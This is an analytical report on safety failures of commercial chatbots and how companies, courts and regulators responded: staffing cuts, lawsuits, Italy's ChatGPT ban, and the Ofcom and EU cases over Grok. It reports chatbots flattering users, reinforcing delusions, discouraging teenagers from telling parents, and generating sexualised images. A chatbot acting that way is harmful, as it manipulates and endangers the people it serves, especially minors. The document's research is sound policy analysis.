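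| Google | Gebru and Mitchell dismissed, December 2020 to February 2021 | None from a chatbot | Bard's telescope error, February 2023 | 2 years |
| Google | Researchers moved to DeepMind, April 2024 | Bard, Gemini's images | AI Overviews on rocks and glue, May 2024 | 1 month |
| Meta | Responsible AI team dispersed, November 2023 | BlenderBot, Galactica | Sexual role-play with accounts posing as minors, April 2025 | 17 months |
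| OpenAI | Superalignment team dissolved, May 2024 | Laziness, gibberish | Flattery, April 2025 | 11 months |
| xAI | Three senior safety staff leave, December 2025 | Grok's text failures | Sexualised images, late December 2025 | About 3 weeks |

Some popular accusations don't fit the dates. Tay came before Microsoft had an ethics team. Sydney came a month before Microsoft closed that team, so the closure can't have caused Sydney's failures, although the earlier reduction might have. Gemini's image failures came before Google moved its researchers.

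Most of the long gaps between a team cut and the next failure are weak evidence that the cut caused the failure. At Google or OpenAI, almost any date in 2023 or 2024 was followed by a public failure within a year or so, whether or not a team had just been cut. The shortest gap at Google is also weak evidence. Google had been testing the forerunner of AI Overviews since 2023, so a reorganisation in April 2024 can have had little effect on what the product did in May.

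Sydney is a better case for the critics. The complaint from India arrived in November 2022, about a month after Microsoft had reduced the team to seven people, who were trying to anticipate the effects of releasing OpenAI's technology. Thirty people would have been more likely to notice the complaint and try to reproduce it. But Microsoft had begun testing Sydney in India in late 2020, when the team was at its largest.

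xAI's gap is the shortest and the hardest to dismiss, because the people who left had been responsible for exactly this kind of harm. However, xAI had relaxed its rules on sexual material by the summer, months before they resigned, and Ba, who was in charge of safety, stayed until February. They may have left because of decisions that would have led to the images anyway. Grok's failures in February, May and July 2025 happened before any of these resignations, while the company had hardly any safety staff, which points to a shortage and not a cut.

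The failures were often outside the work of the staff who had gone. OpenAI's superalignment team was preparing for AI far more capable than GPT-4o, and its job did not include checking whether ChatGPT praised bad business ideas. The case of Gemini's images doesn't clearly support either side. Google was trying to reduce bias, as an ethics team would have asked, but Mitchell criticised it for not working through how people would use the feature, and that kind of analysis was her speciality.

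Meta's dispersal of its team fits this explanation better, because the rules for companion chatbots needed the judgement of people who study harm. But Meta's chief ethicist was among those who approved the standards, so at least one specialist was involved in the decision.

### Comparing companies by the size of their teams

xAI had the smallest safety team and arguably the worst record. Hedley, a former OpenAI adviser quoted on the website of Encode, an AI policy group, says that the number of its safety incidents is "far out of proportion to its market share". That is an opinion and not a measurement, but it is plausible, since Grok has produced several scandals in two years.

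The comparison is imperfect, though, because Grok makes many of its mistakes in public on X and Musk wanted it to be less restrained than its rivals. A larger safety team with the same instructions might have reduced accidents, such as the Hitler posts that old code led to, but not the answers that came from deliberate choices.

Among the other companies, the size of the safety staff is a poor predictor of public failures. Microsoft added specialists in the year before Copilot invented remarks by Putin in February 2024. OpenAI had a safety staff many times the size of xAI's when it released the flattering update. Those staff may have prevented other failures, but even hundreds of specialists can evidently miss a problem that makes the news.

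The existing staff counts aren't comparable enough for a proper study. Microsoft's 350 included everyone who worked on responsible AI at least part of the time. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* gives a much narrower count for xAI. Devin Kim, a former engineer, testified in October 2026 that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training. That matches what Siddiqui and colleagues heard, although Kim may have been one of their sources. Even with good counts, five companies and a few dozen failures would be too few to separate the effect of staffing from that of haste, management or luck.

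The most serious complication is that haste can cause both the cuts and the failures. Montgomery explained the October 2022 reduction by saying the pressure from Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella to get OpenAI's models to customers was "very very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he didn't think he would, because the pressures remained the same. Microsoft launched the new Bing four months after the reduction. A company under that pressure will shrink a group that slows it down and will also release products too early, so failures would follow cuts even if the cuts didn't cause them. If Microsoft had kept the 30 people without easing the deadline, it might have identified more risks and still launched on the same date.

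### Specialists who could not stop a launch

There is direct evidence that warnings from specialists didn't always change the product. In 2022 Microsoft's ethics and society team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E. In testing, the team had found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea and released the tool in several countries. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, but even by its account the team could only propose changes.

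Before several of the chatbot failures, somebody had already identified a danger, though not always the one that later made the news. Microsoft went ahead with GPT-4 against OpenAI's advice, Google launched Bard over two reviewers' objections, and OpenAI released the flattering update despite its testers' doubts. Safety teams at X had reportedly warned managers about sexual images before Grok's editing tool went live there. Hiring more people to identify dangers would not have changed who made the decisions.

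Reviewers' lack of a veto explains more of the record than the cuts do, but not all of it. A veto doesn't help when reviewers see nothing wrong. Gemini's image feature passed its internal reviews, and Meta's reviewers could have rejected the rules on romantic conversations with children but approved them. Preventing those two failures would have required better reviewers, or reviewers with more time, and losing experienced people could do real damage in such cases.

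Four of the companies defended their changes by saying that safety work would continue elsewhere. Moving specialists into product teams can make sense because they learn about a feature while it is still easy to change, whereas a central team may first see it a week before launch. But these specialists usually report to a manager with a deadline. Central reviewers are more independent, though Google's central reviewers still lost the argument over Bard.

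Musk made the most radical version of this defence. He dismissed other companies' safety teams as powerless fake departments that existed to calm outsiders, which fairly describes how some of them ended up. His alternative, making safety everyone's job, is even weaker. It gives no particular person the duty to switch a product off, and X was slow to restrict Grok's image tool.

xAI has since started to recruit. After the scandal it advertised for safety staff, including someone to build software that detects abuse and material harmful to children, and a manager to handle requests from the police. That didn't close the gap. On 16 October 2026 Julie Menin, the Speaker of New York City Council, demonstrated at a hearing that Grok could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds. The company's witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, said its safety team could investigate the incident.

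Microsoft says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* that it now has a central process before release "to verify that risks have been appropriately addressed". This is closer to what the Bard reviewers lacked. But it works only if product managers can't bypass it. Microsoft reportedly bypassed the Deployment Safety Board when it tested GPT-4 in India.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

The most detailed public allegations about how a chatbot company treated its safety advocates come from Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and later led work on research tools for Grok. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in California for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), his complaint alleges he repeatedly warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from encouraging discrimination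 to spreading weapons of mass destruction. He says his supervisor, Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present his safety concerns to the company's leaders.

The complaint largely blames Ba rather than Musk, alleging that Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored him. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) adds an allegation that Ba tried to avoid safety testing that the European Union required for a model called Grok Code 1, and would rather have released a riskier model than one that performed worse. The former employees who spoke to The Verge blamed Musk. The two accounts can't both be entirely right about who resisted the safeguards, and replacing a manager would solve the problem if Ba was responsible but not if Musk was.

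If Kim proves all of this, he will have shown that a senior manager overruled and dismissed an employee who asked for more testing. That would support the explanation that safety staff had too little power more than the explanation that there were too few of them. It would be weaker evidence about the cause of the sexualised images, because xAI dismissed him three months before it released the editing tool on X, and the warnings in his complaint were mainly about other dangers.

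Kim repeated his claims at the council hearing in October, after the company missed an earlier session and the council issued a subpoena. According to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, he testified that his boss had called AI safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. He also testified that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. Castillo Madrid said under oath that she knew nothing about his dismissal. Menin told reporters afterwards that she believed the witness was lying.

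Kim now runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, which announced his appointment the week before he sued, so he has a professional interest in the subject as well as a financial interest in the case. He is asking for compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that the companies broke the law. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters when he filed the suit. As of June, no court had tested his claims, and Kang's October article mentions no ruling. The case is in Santa Clara County Superior Court, and a law firm's post, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, gives its number as 26CV495445.

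## What made companies change, embarrassment, lawsuits or regulators

Devin Kim is suing over how xAI treated an employee, but most of the legal action against the five companies concerns what their chatbots did to the public, and it comes from regulators, state attorneys general and users' families. The record mostly supports the common view that embarrassment changes companies faster than law does. So far there is little evidence for the other part of that view, that law brings deeper change because a regulator or court can order lasting changes, while an embarrassed company will do whatever ends the bad headlines.

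### Eleven changes compared

The table counts the days from the first wide public complaint to the first change in the product, unless it names another starting point.

| Change | Days to change | Legal action pending | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft takes Tay offline, March 2016 | Under 1 | None known | Patch |
| Microsoft caps Bing conversations, February 2023 | A few | None known | Patch |
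| Google pauses Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024 | 1, from Google's first response | None known | Patch, with process changes promised 5 days later |
| Google limits AI Overviews, May 2024 | About 7 | None known | Patch covering whole classes of searches |
| OpenAI withdraws the flattering update, April 2025 | 3 | None known | Patch, with a launch rule promised 4 days later |
| xAI publishes Grok's prompts, May 2025 | 2 | None known | Process change |
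| Meta deletes its rules allowing romance with children, August 2025 | 0, because it acted before Reuters published, but about 120 from the first press tests | Over social media, not chatbots | Patch |
| OpenAI retrains ChatGPT for users in distress, October 2025 | 36 to 66, from a lawsuit by a dead teenager's parents | Yes | Process change |
| X stops Grok undressing real people there, January 2026 | About 17 | Yes, for 2 or 3 days | Patch |
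| Meta announces alerts to parents about self-harm, July 2026 | About 330, from the Reuters report | Yes, mainly over social media | Process change |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | About 60, from Florida's lawsuit | Yes | Between a patch and a process change |

All six changes that followed embarrassment alone came within about a week. When legal action over the chatbot itself was pending, the fastest change took 17 days and the others at least five weeks. The kind of repair explains part of the difference. Microsoft could cap Bing's conversations without retraining anything, whereas OpenAI spent weeks retraining a model and would have needed that time whatever the source of the pressure. Lawsuits also tend to follow deaths and abuse, which are harder problems to fix than a search engine's recommendation to eat rocks.

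OpenAI's launch rule of May 2025 is the deepest promise in the table. The company made it a week after an embarrassing fault over which there is no known lawsuit. Google promised better launch processes within days of pausing Gemini's image generation. X's block on undressing people in images, made while a regulator was investigating, was a patch. On this evidence, legal pressure has not produced deeper changes than bad publicity.

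But nobody outside the companies could enforce the promises they made out of embarrassment. xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring, which failed its first serious test within eight weeks. Three months after OpenAI introduced a new launch rule, it released GPT-5 with faults it later had to correct. The law's main advantage may be that it can still enforce a promise after reporters have moved on, but too few cases have reached that stage to tell.

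Embarrassment can also fail to change a company. The Wall Street Journal's tests did not lead Meta to delete the passages on romance with children from its chatbot rules. Meta deleted them four months later, when Reuters had the document and was asking about particular sentences that Meta could hardly defend or deny.

### Italy's ban and its annulled fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used both a fast power and a slow one against ChatGPT. Ten days after a data breach on 20 March 2023, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, which in practice meant blocking the chatbot there. According to the judgment of Rome's civil court, Tribunale di Roma (2026), OpenAI then supplied information and offered to cooperate, and on 11 April, 12 days after the ban, the Garante suspended it and ordered several measures, including an information campaign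 in the Italian mass media by 15 May.

The slower procedure ended in November 2024 with a €15 million fine and an order to run a six-month publicity campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it, had not shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had not explained its use of data clearly enough, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also found that the company had never run the campaign ordered in 2023. If so, the ban had succeeded only in part.

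On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the fine without considering those findings. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company with a single base in the EU deals mainly with that country's regulator. OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian ban. The Irish regulator recognised it as the company's European base on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had opened penalty proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before this recognition, but the court held that any undecided case had to move to Ireland.

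In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations, so OpenAI may still have to answer them. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European enforcement record on generative AI as one fine and "zero survivors".

The temporary ban got OpenAI to negotiate within 12 days. The fine took 19 months to impose, and the court struck it down 16 months later. The quick measure worked better than the slow one, which is close to the reverse of the common view. Neither measure dealt with anything ChatGPT wrote, but the Garante had faulted OpenAI for lacking age checks nine months before the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company.

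### Lawsuits over ChatGPT and teenagers

That family sued in August 2025. OpenAI has since added parental controls and other protections for teenagers. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) gives the company's position in October 2026, which is that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. These users get a version of the model with limits on violence, self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which combined stronger safeguards with parental controls.

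These measures did not stop the lawsuits. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, British Columbia followed in September, and dozens of private suits are pending, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On 14 October eight more states sued in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. By comparison, 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

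The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Arizona also alleges that it encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. The excessive agreeableness is the flattery problem of April 2025, which OpenAI had treated as a fault in testing. The states now cite it as evidence that the company deceived consumers, which could cost OpenAI much more.

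OpenAI replied that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or building skills, and that they spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. Those figures are fair evidence against the claim that ChatGPT harms most teenagers, but they are little help in judging the risk to the few who talk to it for hours. OpenAI found that its safeguards weakened in long conversations.

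The states' demands go further than any change OpenAI has made. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they are asking for damages, civil penalties and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on developing AI models that improve themselves, unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values. That would be a severe launch rule imposed from outside the company. It has little connection with the harm to children that the suits describe, so a court could easily refuse it and grant the rest.

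OpenAI says it wants to work with the states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This position is self-interested, but lawsuits do have a weakness here, since an order against OpenAI would not bind Google or xAI.

### Meta's settlement and its chatbots

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The settlement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Levy notes that the measures applied only to Meta, but that the company quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A company that has accepted costly restrictions has good reason to want its rivals to face them too, so a settlement can lead to changes at companies it doesn't cover.

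Chatbots were a side issue in that litigation. The leaked rules on chatbots and children drew a Senate inquiry, a letter from state attorneys general and orders from the US Federal Trade Commission requiring several companies to provide information. These can expose how a company made its decisions, but they can't force it to change a chatbot. Meta nevertheless announced its alerts to parents in July 2026, the month before it settled, and extended parental supervision to the Meta AI app in October. It may have wanted to show the states that it took children's safety seriously across its products. The dates fit that explanation, but Meta may also have been slowly carrying out plans it made after the Reuters report.

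California's companion-chatbot law requires every operator of such a product to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The requirement applies even to companies that have not faced a lawsuit or scandal.

### Defamation and Google's answers

People and businesses have sued Google for defamation over false statements in its AI answers, and German courts have begun to hold the company liable for false AI Overviews. A claimant has to show that the statement was about them, so defamation law doesn't help someone who followed bad advice about liver tests. And the obvious remedy is to remove the false statement, which a company can do without changing how it produces answers.

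Defamation law, like embarrassment, can lead a company to remove individual mistakes without preventing new ones. It could become a stronger incentive if there were so many claims that preventing mistakes cost less than removing them one by one.

### Where the Grok cases stand

Regulators responded unusually quickly to Grok's images. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, eight days after the image of two girls that led to Grok's first apology. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January and sent X legally binding requests for information the following week. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator did the same on 3 February.

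X limited the image tool to paying users on 8 or 9 January, which Rankin describes as a response to the bans and investigations. Ofcom had not yet opened its case, so it can only have influenced that decision through its questions and the threat of an investigation. X blocked the tool from undressing real people two or three days after Ofcom opened the case, though X had apparently been tightening its controls before then.

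#### Ofcom

On 14 October 2026 Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. It had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out its case and invite X to respond before any final decision. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It has promised a further update before the end of the year. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom is now deciding whether X met its legal duties.

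The investigation has already led X to close a gap in its age checks for pornography, which Ofcom had pointed out. Unlike most of the faults in the table, this one was fixed without a viral screenshot, because the regulator could demand evidence that the public never sees. Because X fixed the gap, Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties to children for the time being and made no finding on them, so there is no ruling on how long the gap existed or why.

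Ofcom has limited power over chatbots. The Online Safety Act generally does not cover pictures that a chatbot makes without searching the web, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. Ofcom's case therefore leaves out the separate Grok app and website, where X's January changes had the least effect. The changes had more effect on the Grok account on X, where the law applied, but strangers could also see the pictures there, so either the law or embarrassment could explain the difference.

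Ofcom also explained in February that such cases take months chiefly because a company must have a full chance to respond if the decision is to survive a challenge. A month later, the Italian judgment showed how a procedural mistake can undo years of work. But harm can continue while a case runs. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, wrote in a letter to a House of Lords committee (*Online Safety Act*, 2026) that even an interim court order to restrict a site requires about as much evidence as a full one. He suggested giving Ofcom a new power to make a company act temporarily in urgent cases, similar to the one the Garante used against ChatGPT.

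Fines may not deter some companies. Griffiths reported that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act, worth more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000, or about 2%. Most of the others were small services based overseas, and Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay. When the committee asked about the size of penalties, he said the issue now came "into people's eyeline in the executive suites".

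#### The European Commission

The Commission's case rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks in their services. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk assessment before adding Grok's features. X had to do this for any feature with a critical impact on its risks. Of the laws in this record, this one comes closest to a launch rule already in force when a failure happened, but it did not prevent the failure.

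Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. After analysing the legal and technical links between the two services, Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to include it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid the duty to assess its riskiest feature by deciding that the feature is a separate product. The Commission had not decided the case when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026.

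The same duty may soon be tested in ChatGPT's case. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission has classed ChatGPT as large enough for extra obligations under the Act.

X's earlier dispute with the Commission suggests that a decision might change the company's conduct. Late in 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules, in a case that did not involve Grok. In July 2026 it accepted X's proposed measures to correct the violations, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Musk is also trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has said it will join him (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*), so a company can evidently comply with a ruling while contesting it. The case is modest evidence that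 law works slowly but does eventually change a company's conduct.

#### The American states

Virginia and Oregon sued X, xAI and related companies on 23 November 2026, and New Mexico sued Musk and xAI on 1 December. All three states rely on consumer protection laws and want court orders and the profits from the alleged conduct. Virginia also wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, and New Mexico wants $5,000. Any penalty depends on how a court counts violations. At Virginia's rate, 10,000 violations would cost $25 million, which is small beside Meta's settlement, but the state has left the number of violations for the trial.

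New Mexico's complaint goes further than the others in one respect. It alleges that the companies trained Grok on children's personal data and photographs from X, according to The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026; the headline omits "New"). It also alleges that they ignored repeated warnings from employees, testers and users. Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

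The suits came more than ten months after X's block, so they cannot have caused it. They could still affect the separate app and website, where Virginia says people kept making such pictures, and where users openly shared ways around the limits.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers sexual and intimate images made without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban is part of a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025, before the Grok scandal, and it was published as law on 24 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

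Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* lists what companies and professional users may no longer do:

- put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making such images
- put one on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent them
- use a system in order to make them

The rule about safety measures matters most for a general chatbot like Grok because it applies regardless of what the company intended. A company can break it by releasing an image tool without adequate safeguards, as critics say xAI did. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reports that violations can bring penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

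This law is the best support for the idea that legislation brings broader and more lasting change. It took about eleven months from the outcry, compared with 17 days for X's own block, but it binds every company in the market and remains in force after public attention fades.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most visited sites for undressing people in photographs were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. In a test of ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, none rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude version for free. The test did not use a photograph of a real person, because that would itself have been abusive, so it could not show how the sites would handle one. For the same reason, regulators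 may need access to the sites' systems or photographs donated by volunteers for testing.

Before the law passed, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully settled how national authorities and its own AI Office would divide enforcement. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. That is a good question for X, because the Digital Services Act already covered the platform. The argument is less persuasive for the small sites in the test, which are far below the size at which the Act's risk-assessment duties begin.

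### Whether the pressure caused the changes

No regulator or court has made a final ruling on Grok's pictures. Ofcom's case has been open for nearly eleven months and the Commission's for more than ten. Until there are rulings, nobody can compare what a regulator would order with what an embarrassed company does on its own, so the claim that law changes companies more deeply than embarrassment does remains partly a prediction.

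Companies also often act before any ruling, which makes it easy to underestimate or overestimate the law's influence. X closed the gap in its age checks as soon as Ofcom raised it, and the gap would probably have stayed open without the investigation. By contrast, OpenAI was already working on a test for flattery when users complained in 2025, and it may have been planning some of its protections for teenagers before anyone sued.

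Timing alone cannot show whether embarrassment or regulators made a company act, because the screenshots that embarrass the company also prompt regulators to write to it. Comparing episodes helps a little. xAI switched off the bot that praised Hitler with no regulator known to be involved, and did so much faster than X blocked the undressing of real people, when Ofcom was asking questions and other governments were threatening action. If legal pressure were the main reason for speed, the second response should have been faster. The difference is more likely commercial, since the Hitler posts had no commercial value, while the image tool was bringing Grok new users.

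Embarrassment does not explain one change well, the promise by X and xAI in January to block such images in places where they were illegal. A law gives a company a reason to treat one country's users differently from another's, while bad publicity crosses borders and does not.
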